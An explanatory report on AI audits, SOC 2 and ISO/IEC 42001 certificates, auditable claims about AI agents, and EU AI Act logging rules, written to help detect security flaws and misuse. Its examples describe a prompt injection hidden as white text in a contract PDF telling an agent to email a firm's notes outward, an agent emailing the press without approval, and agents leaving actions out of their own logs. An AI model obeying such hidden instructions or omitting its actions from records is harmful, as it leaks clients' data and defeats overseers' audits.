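# Audit reports and certifications as tools for finding security problems, misuse and unexpected changes in AI systems

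## What audits, audit reports and certificates are

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, using evidence. Companies have long let outsiders examine their accounts, products and computer security, and the practice now extends to companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). The auditor writes an audit report, which gives the audit's scope, criteria, tests, findings and conclusion. A certificate is a much shorter document, valid for a limited time, in which a certifying body states that a named object met a named standard.

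The vocabulary comes from standards-writers and accountants, whose definitions differ slightly. *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines an audit as a process of getting relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. Somebody has to set those requirements before the audit begins, or the auditor won't know what information to collect. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the object as a user. ISO/IEC still counts a consultant's audit as first-party if the company being audited controls the consultant.

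In accounting, an attestation is an examiner's signed opinion on a claim made by the organisation being examined. Standards writers use the word for any statement that something fulfils its requirements, so they also count certificates as attestations. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifying body is competent to do its work, and is not an assessment of that body's clients.

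| Document | Who issues it | Who usually pays | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit report | The auditor | The organisation under examination, or a customer who orders the audit | Management, customers, investors, insurers, regulators |
| Attestation, such as a SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | The service provider | The provider's present and prospective customers, business partners, regulators |
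| Certificate | A certifying body | The organisation that wants the certificate | Buyers and partners, often without seeing the audit behind it |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, with authority from government, contracts or the market | The certifying body | Anyone deciding whether to trust a certificate |

In most of these arrangements, the party being examined pays the examiner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for other ways of paying auditors, so that they depend less on the companies they audit. Independent examiners are also fairly scarce. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies were active in the country's AI assurance market, and third-party firms made up a relatively small portion of it.

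### The parts of an audit report

ContractPod Technologies (2025) sells contract-management software that includes Leah, an AI contract analyst that runs partly on technology from OpenAI and IBM. The company's SOC 2 report, by the audit firm A-LIGN, is fairly typical of such reports.

The report opens with the claim, in which ContractPod's president confirms, to the best of his knowledge, that the company has described its system accurately and that its controls were suitably designed and worked. A control is any measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a background check on new staff or a rule that someone must approve changes to code. The company wrote the description, chose the criteria and listed the controls, and A-LIGN examined only what management had specified.

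The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which offers five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. ContractPod Technologies chose security, availability and confidentiality. It left out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, and is probably the category closest to whether Leah reads a contract correctly.

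The audit covers the service as staff in six cities ran it from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024. It excludes the Microsoft cloud that hosts the software. It also assumes that customers will do nine things themselves, including reviewing the system's input and output for completeness and accuracy. A law department that uses Leah is therefore responsible for checking Leah's work.

Tests and results fill more than a hundred pages of tables, which list each control, the auditor's test and the result. A-LIGN tested controls by asking staff, watching them apply a control, inspecting documents and settings, and repeating the control independently. To check that people can report misconduct anonymously, for example, the auditor asked a senior security engineer about the hotline, watched an employee call it, and inspected the hotline number and the staff handbook. An engineer's answer is much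 weaker evidence than a procedure the auditor has repeated, so the tests deserve as much attention as the results.

Exceptions are cases in which a test showed that a control did not work as described. KPMG describes revealing such deviations as part of the purpose of a SOC 2 examination. In the opinion, which comes near the front of ContractPod's report, well before the tables, the auditor judges whether the claim holds "in all material respects". This wording allows for failures that the auditor considers too small to change the conclusion. For example, CDCK, a company that hosts online forums, had exceptions in its *SOC 2 Report for the Discourse Software as a Service (SaaS) System* (2026), but the auditor, Schellman, still gave a favourable opinion for the year to 31 May 2026. Management responded to the exceptions in a separate section, and Schellman expressly gave no opinion on those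 responses.

A reader can therefore often learn more from the exceptions than from the badge on a company's website. Suppose an auditor samples 25 people who left a company and finds that three still had working accounts a month after leaving. The reader then knows which control failed, roughly how often, and what kind of intruder could exploit the failure. The company may well get the same favourable opinion, and display the same badge, as a competitor with no failures.

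Results with no exceptions also need careful reading. "No exceptions noted" beside an inspection of the staff handbook shows that the handbook exists and has the right contents, which is only a little help to someone worried about an AI system. Sometimes a control had no reason to operate. ContractPod Technologies requires staff to sign the handbook again whenever it changes, but the handbook did not change that year, so A-LIGN had nothing to test.

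### SOC 2, Type I and Type II

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that certified public accountants issue. According to AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, the reports are meant to give users the information they need to assess the risks of outsourcing a service. A SOC 2 report is an attestation on a service provider's controls and comes in two types. AICPA has also posted a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor in this market.

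A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one date. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform that the non-profit uses to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that the design of the controls as of 1 August 2025 would give reasonable assurance of security if they operated effectively. The examination did not cover whether they did. For example, METR reviews its staff's access rights every quarter. For a Type I report, the auditor asks whether such a review, if carried out, would catch people with access they should not have.

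For a Type II report, the auditor would also ask to see records of the reviews. This type covers how controls operated over a period, six to twelve months according to Deloitte, and describes the tests and their results. Deloitte says companies most often get a Type I report only in their first year. A supplier that still offers only a Type I report in its third year should probably expect questions about it.

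### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, is a standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to manage its work with AI, not a piece of software. The standard requires top management to adopt an AI policy. The organisation must also assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, conduct internal audits and correct the problems it finds. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in March 2026.

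The organisation decides what its own management system covers. It also writes a statement of applicability, in which it lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It need not adopt every control in the standard's annex, and it may add its own. Two certified companies can therefore use quite different controls.

None of this limits how a model may behave or how often it may fail. A company could in principle hold the certificate and run a chatbot that an attacker can easily fool, provided it had assessed the risk, decided how to treat it and kept the records. The certificate is still evidence that somebody in the company has the job of thinking about such failures. Evidence about the chatbot itself has to come from elsewhere, such as the technical tests in AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents.

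How much weight a certificate deserves depends on who issued it. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) sets rules for certifying bodies, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess them. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not perform their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work. Each auditor needs a university-level education or its equivalent, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of training and some recent auditing experience.

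Before the audit, the client must report any information that it will not show the certifier, such as source code or raw data. The certifier, which the client pays, then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material. If it decides that it cannot, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access.

The leader of an audit team should normally have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three audits of information-security management are enough. This exception is understandable for a new standard, but it means that some current certificates come from teams whose leaders gained their audit experience in information security.

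ISO/IEC requires a certificate to state which version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and to include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A vendor that calls a chatbot "ISO 42001 certified" therefore contradicts its own certificate.

### System cards and benchmark scores

People often read system cards as if they were audit reports. A system card is a developer's own, first-party account of a model's behaviour, risks and safety tests, and Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". The contrast with an audit is less sharp than it sounds, because system cards frequently cite outside testers, some of whom had access to non-public information. A system card also usually contains far more information about what a model does than a SOC 2 report. However, the developer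 can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the outside testers' work.

A benchmark score is the result of running a system on a fixed set of tasks. ISO/IEC calls this testing, which means determining a characteristic by a set procedure. If a model resists 92 percent of the hostile instructions in a test set, that score alone does not show whether 92 percent is enough or whether customers get the version that was tested. An auditor can use the score as evidence once somebody has stated the required threshold and the version.

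The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, suggests in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that AI audits should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations, as well as its governance controls. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 mostly cover governance. For performance and limitations, a buyer needs test results, and ideally an examiner with enough access to check them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to label how much confidence such deeper audits deserve.

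### Three diagnostic uses

For someone trying to find out what is wrong with an AI system, these documents have three possible uses.

One use of an audit report is to locate a security weakness. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor of a model developer should obtain its SOC 2 and ISO 42001 reports where they exist, confirm that those audits covered the training environment, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure, and check whether the company fixed what earlier auditors found. Old, unresolved exceptions are a good place to start looking for weaknesses.

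Audit reports can also help people notice misuse, though mostly indirectly. An auditor can establish whether the developer logs all use of the interface that customers' programs use to reach the model, and whether anyone regularly reads the logs. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to check both. The people who read the logs then have to catch any particular abuser.

The remaining use of an audit report is as a baseline, a dated description of a system that reviewers can compare with its later state to detect changes. Even a report with no exceptions is useful for this if it records versions and settings precisely enough.

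A report is evidence about a past state, which limits all three uses. Insight Assurance signed its report on METR four and a half months after the date to which its opinion applies. The auditors of ContractPod Technologies, METR and CDCK all warn, in nearly the same words, that conditions may change and controls may become inadequate. AI systems change faster than most, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a correct conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. If an auditor records a chatbot's filters in June and an engineer loosens them in August, the June report won't show the change. To find it, someone has to check the filters again and compare them with the June record.

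## Turning a statement about an AI system into one that can be checked

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. A vendor who says "our agent is safe" hasn't specified what counts as safe, which version and period the claim covers, or what evidence would count against it. If the agent then emails a client's file to a newspaper, the vendor can reply that "safe" meant something else. Giving an auditor more access would not help, because the auditor would still have nothing definite to compare the evidence with.

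Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone judges the evidence:

- the policy that the agent is supposed to follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who or what writes each of them
- a decision rule, which fixes what the auditor will conclude from the records

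The writers matter because whether an auditor can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

Zhao adapts all this from accounting. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on matters other than past accounts, a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained before accepting a job. Zhao leaves out other parts of professional practice, including sampling, auditor independence and materiality (the allowance for minor failures). Without that allowance, a single exception defeats a claim, which makes the method much stricter than a SOC 2 examination like CDCK's.

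### Supported, contradicted, undecidable

An auditor can reach three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record where it should appear must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if every recorded action in scope met the policy and there is evidence that no such action is missing from the records. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

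The idea of an undecidable verdict comes from *Auditable Agents*, an earlier paper by an overlapping group (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Nian and colleagues judge single actions, and they prove that if a log lacks a field on which a rule depends, nobody can decide from that log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, if a certain tool may run only after a user approves, but the log has no approval field, an auditor cannot tell from ten million logged tool calls whether the agent obeyed the rule even once. Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, but it means that whoever designs the log decides, often months before any audit, which claims an auditor will be able to check.

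### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao works through an example using invented records, without running an agent. In the example, a firm has an agent that can read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

To make this auditable, Zhao writes down a policy, P-7, version 3. Each email the agent sends outside the firm with an attachment must fall within a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The claim then becomes that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met this policy. An auditor can determine whether this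 is true from three logs, kept by the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through.

The new claim is narrower than the old one. It does not cover emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient in one step. A customer who thought someone read each email before it was sent would learn, before any audit, that the firm never meant that.

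Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent is allowed to email any address, although its task involves one outside lawyer, and that the firm has set up an approval step. These facts are relevant to security, but the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the claim about March is true.

All three logs match for one email, tx-19. The server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user called Alvarez approved a grant, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered it a second later to the same recipient with the same hash, so this email met the policy. Confirming the claim about March still requires the same match for every other delivery.

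Email tx-23 went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's name from the agent's own chat window, but no grant. The gateway's log shows the delivery, and the hash matches. The server's log is complete for the period in which a grant could have existed, and it contains none that covers this email. This contradicts the firm's claim that *every* email met the policy, however many other emails were properly approved.

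The evidence that somebody clicked "yes" is an entry that the agent's own software wrote, so the verdict is more than a technicality. *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body, likewise says that an agent must not treat such a local confirmation as sufficient authorisation. If the firm's policy had accepted clicks in the chat window, tx-23 might have complied, but the firm would have had no evidence of approval except what the agent wrote about itself. The verdict does not settle whether Alvarez wanted to send the email or who is legally responsible for it.

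A third email, tx-31, also has no grant in any surviving record. But the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, and the agent's entry lacks the shared identifier that would link it to entries elsewhere. The lost log may have contained a grant, so reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor classifies the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

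This seems logically right, but it gives a firm with something to hide a reason to lose logs. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information, but does not answer. A buyer could settle this in the contract, for example by treating more than a few undecidable actions as a breach.

In the remaining case, the agent's log carries valid signatures and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the extra one. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The claim covers only what the agent sent, so the auditor can't yet count this email as a violation. The auditor could easily settle the question if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message.

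### What an agent's records must show

Auditors of ordinary businesses already test whether records are complete, authorised and unaltered. These tests are harder to pass for AI agents, because an agent often keeps the only log of its own actions and approvals. Zhao sets three conditions on the evidence: an independent record must cover every action, authorisation must apply to the action's exact arguments (for an email, the recipient and the attachment), and the auditor must test whether the record is complete separately from whether it has been altered.

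Zhao proves that a claim can't be supported without records from independent writers, such as the gateway. The proof assumes that the party under audit (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its own records but never invents any. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, that the party under audit can't alter or forge those records, and that any approval they record from a signed-in account really came from the account's holder. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

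The proofs all depend on one step. If the claim is true in one possible history of March and false in another, but both histories leave exactly the same records, a rule that uses only the records must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one where it is true, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

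To confirm that an agent sent no email without a grant, an auditor needs independent records that cover every email the agent could send. In one history, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. The log is {*a*, *b*} in both histories, so an auditor who reads only that log can never soundly return "supported". The same holds whenever the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any independent record. A gateway helps because it would have recorded *c*. The auditor then has to check the agent's log against the gateway's to confirm that the logged emails were sent, and check the gateway's log against the agent's to find emails the agent left out.

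The claim that the emails were authorised cannot be supported if the independent records do not show that a person approved each one, or if they show an approval without the recipient. The same records could exist even if nobody had approved sending that email to that recipient. A general permission to "send email", for example, would cover the newspaper as well as the lawyer.

Zhao warns that constantly asking a person to confirm individual actions may encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking, and prefers that the person approve a limited batch of actions through the authorisation server. That preference is plausible, but Zhao has no data on it, and a record of either kind of approval doesn't show what the approver understood.

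The condition on integrity is probably the one that buyers overlook most often, because signed logs look like proof. A signature shows who vouched for an entry. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain. Nian and colleagues grade logs on a scale that runs from no protection to append-only, then hash-chained, then signed. But these techniques protect only what is in the log. If the agent never records email *c*, the chain stays intact and every signature still verifies. If the operator holds the keys and no outsider keeps a checkpoint (a dated copy of the chain's latest hash), the operator could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again.

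Zhao cites some experimental support for this in a 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, who injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's surrounding software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. Zhao assumes that logs contain no fabricated entries, but the experiment included them, so actual logs can be worse than the model allows.

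Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the records show an action in scope, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, then the claim is false whatever else happened. Supporting the claim requires records that would have revealed any violation. Even the three conditions together are not enough for that, because emails must also be unable to bypass the gateway.

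The mathematics is simple and almost certainly correct, so the assumptions deserve more scrutiny, especially the one about independence. In the example, the firm's IT department exports the gateway's log and its identity team exports the log of grants. Both groups are independent of the team that runs the agent, which may be enough for an internal audit, but they are still part of the firm. A customer who distrusts the firm would want at least one record to be held by an outsider, such as an email provider.

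Keeping better records is unlikely to slow AI systems much. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds when software checked each action in advance and kept a tamper-evident record. The bigger obstacles are probably storing a second set of logs, comparing it with the first and protecting the personal data in both.

### Six common claims

Zhao applies the method to six statements that companies often make about their agents.

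| Claim | What would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records whose identifiers for the model, tool definitions and controls match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| "Every external action is logged." | Each action, with its arguments, matched in both directions against an independent record | Whether some action bypassed every recorded path |
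| "A person approves every external transmission." | A user-approved grant that covers each action and its arguments and was valid at the time | What the approver understood; legal responsibility |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy's text and version, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hash chain checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus an independent record | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
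| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The exact version tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeatable rerun | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment or data source |

The gap between the statement and what can be checked is probably most serious for "the agent follows policy P". A law firm cares more about whether an email reveals a client's secrets than about whether it has a grant number, but an auditor can check only the grant number from logs. To check for secrets, someone would have to read the emails or trust another AI system to read them.

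Current guidance does not fully cover the claim about documentation. A July 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST addresses documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so its templates have no defined field for an approval step. A company could follow the templates closely and still fail to document the control its customers rely on.

Calling logs "tamper-proof" is an overstatement, because cryptography can make tampering evident but not impossible. A buyer who hears an AI agent's logs described this way should ask which record of the agent's actions is written by something other than the agent.

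Zhao illustrates the claim about evaluation with CatchBench, a benchmark from the same group. It tests methods for spotting agents that have more permissions than their tasks need, known as over-privilege, on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. One set of five rules had an overall F1 score of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 where misses and false alarms both lower the score. That is only a little above the 0.601 for flagging every configuration. The results by source ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of the six sources the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. On the source with the highest score, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored 1.000, so the 0.961 mostly reflects how the data was built.

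Nobody has yet tested whether auditors who use this method reach correct verdicts, or how long it takes them. Zhao proposes a trial in which researchers plant known violations, delete some of the records and count the auditors' errors.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is the main law that requires AI systems to keep logs. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the organisations using it monitor its operation.

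Only logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, have required minimum contents. They must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the results.

For other systems, Article 12 does not specify which records are needed to check a claim or who should write them. A company could comply with a log that its own agent writes, but that log alone could not support the claim that a person approves every external email. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, and a log of them clicking "approve" is not evidence that they can do either.

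Deleted logs can also make a claim impossible to check. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts the same duty on providers. Where six months is enough, a company could lawfully delete its March logs in October, and an auditor who arrived in November would be unable to check much of the March claim.

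None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Machinery will follow separate rules, due to apply by the later date. The regulation cites delays in setting standards and appointing national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

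The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly, and a provider may keep selling new units of the same model without meeting the new requirements. If public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Some high-risk systems may therefore run for years without the logs that Article 12 describes.

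### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft 24970, requires organisations to choose which events to log according to risk. It groups the triggers for logging into normal operation (such as errors and user requests), automated monitoring (such as signs of an attack or of declining performance) and human oversight. Organisations must document the justification for their selection criteria and what happens when the log's memory fills up. The component that writes the log may be outside the AI system, which at least allows for an independent record.

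VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, adds that logs must record details of errors, including failed operations, retries and fallbacks. Outsiders may see the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. An external auditor would have to arrange this before starting work.

The ISO/IEC draft also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao's requirement that the records used to check a claim be specified in advance. If the draft is right, many claims about a new agent's first months will be impossible to confirm or refute, and companies should expect to add log fields as they discover what was missing.

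The European companion, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the system's own automatic logs, whether the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Those claims are fairly specific, which makes them easier to check than a claim that the system is "safe". But the reconstruction relies on those logs, and Zhao's coverage argument applies to any log that the party under audit controls. Where harm would be irreversible, the draft requires providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which may take far longer than six months.

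CEN also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", whereas Zhao uses the word to mean protection against alteration. A vendor's claim that digital signatures guarantee the integrity of its logs may therefore be true only in Zhao's sense.

The most relevant drafts for agents come from the IETF. Kasselman's draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven kinds of information, including the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the tool, the action requested and the time. The list does not include the action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only this minimum would show that the agent asked to send an email and got permission, but not who the email was sent to. Zhao found the same omission in the draft's September successor. A separate IETF proposal comes much closer to meeting Zhao's conditions. It calls for records that outsiders can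 verify without the operator's cooperation and in which omissions can be detected.

In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the ISO/IEC text had reached its final draft and the European text had gone out for comment. Neither was finished when Zhao checked in September. The European catalogue lists publication dates of 30 May 2027 for CEN's standard and 14 June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC's. If both are published on those dates, companies with Annex III systems will have about six months to build logs that meet them.

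## Which system a certificate covers

A certificate may cover the company that sells an AI agent, or the model the agent runs on, but not the settings that the customer's own staff chose. If the danger lies in one of those settings, even an accurate certificate can leave the customer knowing almost nothing about the agent they are using.

Suppose a law firm rents a contract-review agent from a software vendor, which built it on a model from a large AI developer. A paralegal asks the agent to summarise a contract from the other side's lawyers. The PDF contains white text on a white background, with instructions for the agent to email the firm's negotiating notes to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads so that the system follows them.

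Ines's session is an instance, meaning one running use of an AI system. An auditor could examine that instance or any of four broader objects and report something true and reassuring about each.

| Object | A true finding | What the finding leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company: the vendor | It holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and reviews the risk of prompt injection every year | Whether the product resists prompt injection |
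| The model: the trained network alone | In a chat without tools, it ignored 98 of 100 hidden instructions | What it does with the vendor's prompt and an email tool |
| The deployed system: the model with the vendor's prompts, filters and tools | By default, it asks a person before sending email | Whether the firm kept the default |
| The agent: the product as the firm set it up for contract review | It sent nothing when a tester gave it 50 malicious contracts in May | Whether a hidden instruction has got into Ines's session today |
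| The instance: Ines's session | It had read no hidden instructions by 10:00 | What it reads at 10:01, and what colleagues' sessions have read |

Bad findings don't generalise well either. If the agent emails the notes to the attacker during Ines's session, the vendor may still deserve its certificate, because it may have assessed and accepted this risk. A colleague who uses the same agent but never opens the PDF may get good summaries all day.

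*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly distinguishes the things that a digital identity can refer to. Two deployments of the same trained network count as the same model, even if they behave differently. An agent's prompt, permissions and credentials can all change while the model stays the same, and the paper locates most identity-related weaknesses in these changeable parts.

The distinction between system and agent is particularly important for products that customers assemble themselves, such as HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents from templates. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of public documentation for 30 prominent agents, HubSpot has SOC 2 and other compliance certifications, and hired a firm to try to break into Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results. Customers decide whether an agent's actions need approval,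 and agents that start automatically can run without approval. Neither HubSpot nor its customers can vouch for the whole agent, because HubSpot can't foresee every use and customers can't inspect the model.

Only four of the 30 agents had a system card about the agent itself. The Index warns buyers and regulators that documents covering only the model can give false assurance. The survey used public information from the end of 2025, so some companies may have run tests they never published.

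### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone examines a part, draws a correct conclusion about it, and wrongly applies that conclusion to the whole. One variety, configuration drift, arises when prompts, filters or tools change after the audit, but the others can already be present when the auditor signs.

The easiest mistake is to examine only the most visible system. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and on GPT-3.5 as different systems. A favourable report on one would therefore have been poor evidence about the other, despite the shared product name. Developers also run research models, previews for partners, versions for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could spend a month on a well-controlled public chatbot and never learn that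 engineers at the company use an unfiltered version that can edit the company's code.

Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an AI agent that acts on pages for the user. A model that follows written instructions is fairly harmless in a chat window, and people have used browsers with access to their accounts for decades. But in 2025 security researchers found that Comet could carry out commands written on a malicious page, and that attackers could use crafted web addresses to extract data from services the user had connected. Separate examinations of the model and the browser might well have missed these flaws. Perplexity has published research on resisting such attacks, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no third-party testing of Comet.

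Conversely, a buyer may be wrong to reject a product because of a bad result for the bare model. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep a system low-risk even if the model inside it has worrying tendencies.

A well-defended product is not evidence of a well-defended company. A developer may protect its public interface with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring while leaving its training servers or stored models exposed. At least two leading AI companies have had AI research stolen, and Brundage and colleagues think there are probably many more cases. A thief who copies the model can run it without the product's filters, so an auditor's approval of those filters provides very little assurance about how the stolen copy will be used.

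Their remedy is to make the whole company the main unit of analysis and to examine its AI systems, computing hardware and governance together. They include hardware partly because an auditor who knows how a company uses its chips may discover training runs or internal systems that nobody mentioned. This approach seems right for judging the danger a developer poses to the public, but it doesn't help Ines much, because she could have a correct conclusion about the company and still not know what her session has read. The proposal also leaves out her vendor, because it covers only developers of the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a company like the vendor would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model that company builds on.

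### An ID for one session

Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, meaning the particular system a person interacts with. The ID consists of an identifier (a unique string of characters) and attributes (any information that might be useful to someone dealing with the instance). They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft and which people can use to look up its maintenance records.

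In the simplest design, an identifier such as "contract-agent-4:7f3a" has one part for the system and one for the instance. If someone trains the underlying model further, the system part should change, because the old test results may no longer apply. A reopened session should keep its old identifier, because material from earlier in the session can still affect the system's behavior.

Attributes might include past incidents, test results, the system prompt, or the IDs of other instances that this one created. Each attribute can apply to one instance, one user or every version of a system. The vendor's ISO/IEC certificate and a security check of Ines's session could appear side by side in one ID, and a careless reader could mistake the certificate for a check of her session. Chan and colleagues would start with only a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and links between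 instances and the instances they create.

Somebody also has to decide who gets access to the ID. Ines, the websites the agent visits and any other agents it deals with would receive it directly, while auditors and regulators might get it later. Not all of them should see everything, because a system prompt may contain a client's secrets as well as evidence of an attack, and anyone who reads it can pass it on. Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should remain available after the session ends.

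A certificate in an ID is useful only if the ID can withstand three attacks. Suppose the other side's lawyers also use an agent, and Ines receives that agent's ID.

- **Tampering:** an attacker alters the ID on its way to Ines. Ordinary encrypted web connections mostly prevent this.
- **ID spoofing:** an attacker invents an ID and claims that a trusted organisation wrote it. That organisation can defend against this by digitally signing its IDs.
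- **Instance spoofing:** an attacker attaches somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent. The defence is to bind the ID cryptographically to the instance's particular outputs, much as some standards bind a record of origin to a photograph.

Instance spoofing is probably the most dangerous of these for certification, because the certificate is real and has a valid signature but describes a different session.

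Defeating all three attacks would show that the ID is authentic, but not that its contents are true. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have been authentic but out of date. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits of the ID's attributes, but otherwise set aside whether the ID is accurate and whether its author deserves trust. They also note that a user can easily shed a bad history by copying the text of an old session into a new one, which gets a new ID with no link to the old one.

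### Certifying a session as free of prompt injection

In one of their scenarios, adapted here to Ines, an ID is used to certify a single instance. Ines wants to send draft terms to the other side's agent but worries that somebody has planted instructions in the agent. A third party whom both sides trust, either an auditor or the company that runs the agent, searches the agent's interaction history for prompt injections while the agent is running. It finds none and adds a signed certification to the agent's ID. Ines sees the certification and sends the draft.

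This is much closer to what she needs to know than any certificate about the vendor. Its main weakness is that the agent keeps reading after the check. If it opens a malicious web page ten seconds later, Ines will still see the certification. The certifier would at least have to record the last message covered, and either repeat the check or withdraw the certification whenever the agent reads something new. The software that searches for injections can also miss them, so the certifier can truthfully say only that none were found.

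The loss of privacy is severe, because the certifier sees the entire history. A law firm's history contains its clients' confidential documents, and the firm may have no right to show them to an outsider. The company that runs the agent may already hold the history, so having it do the check would expose less, but it would be certifying its own service.

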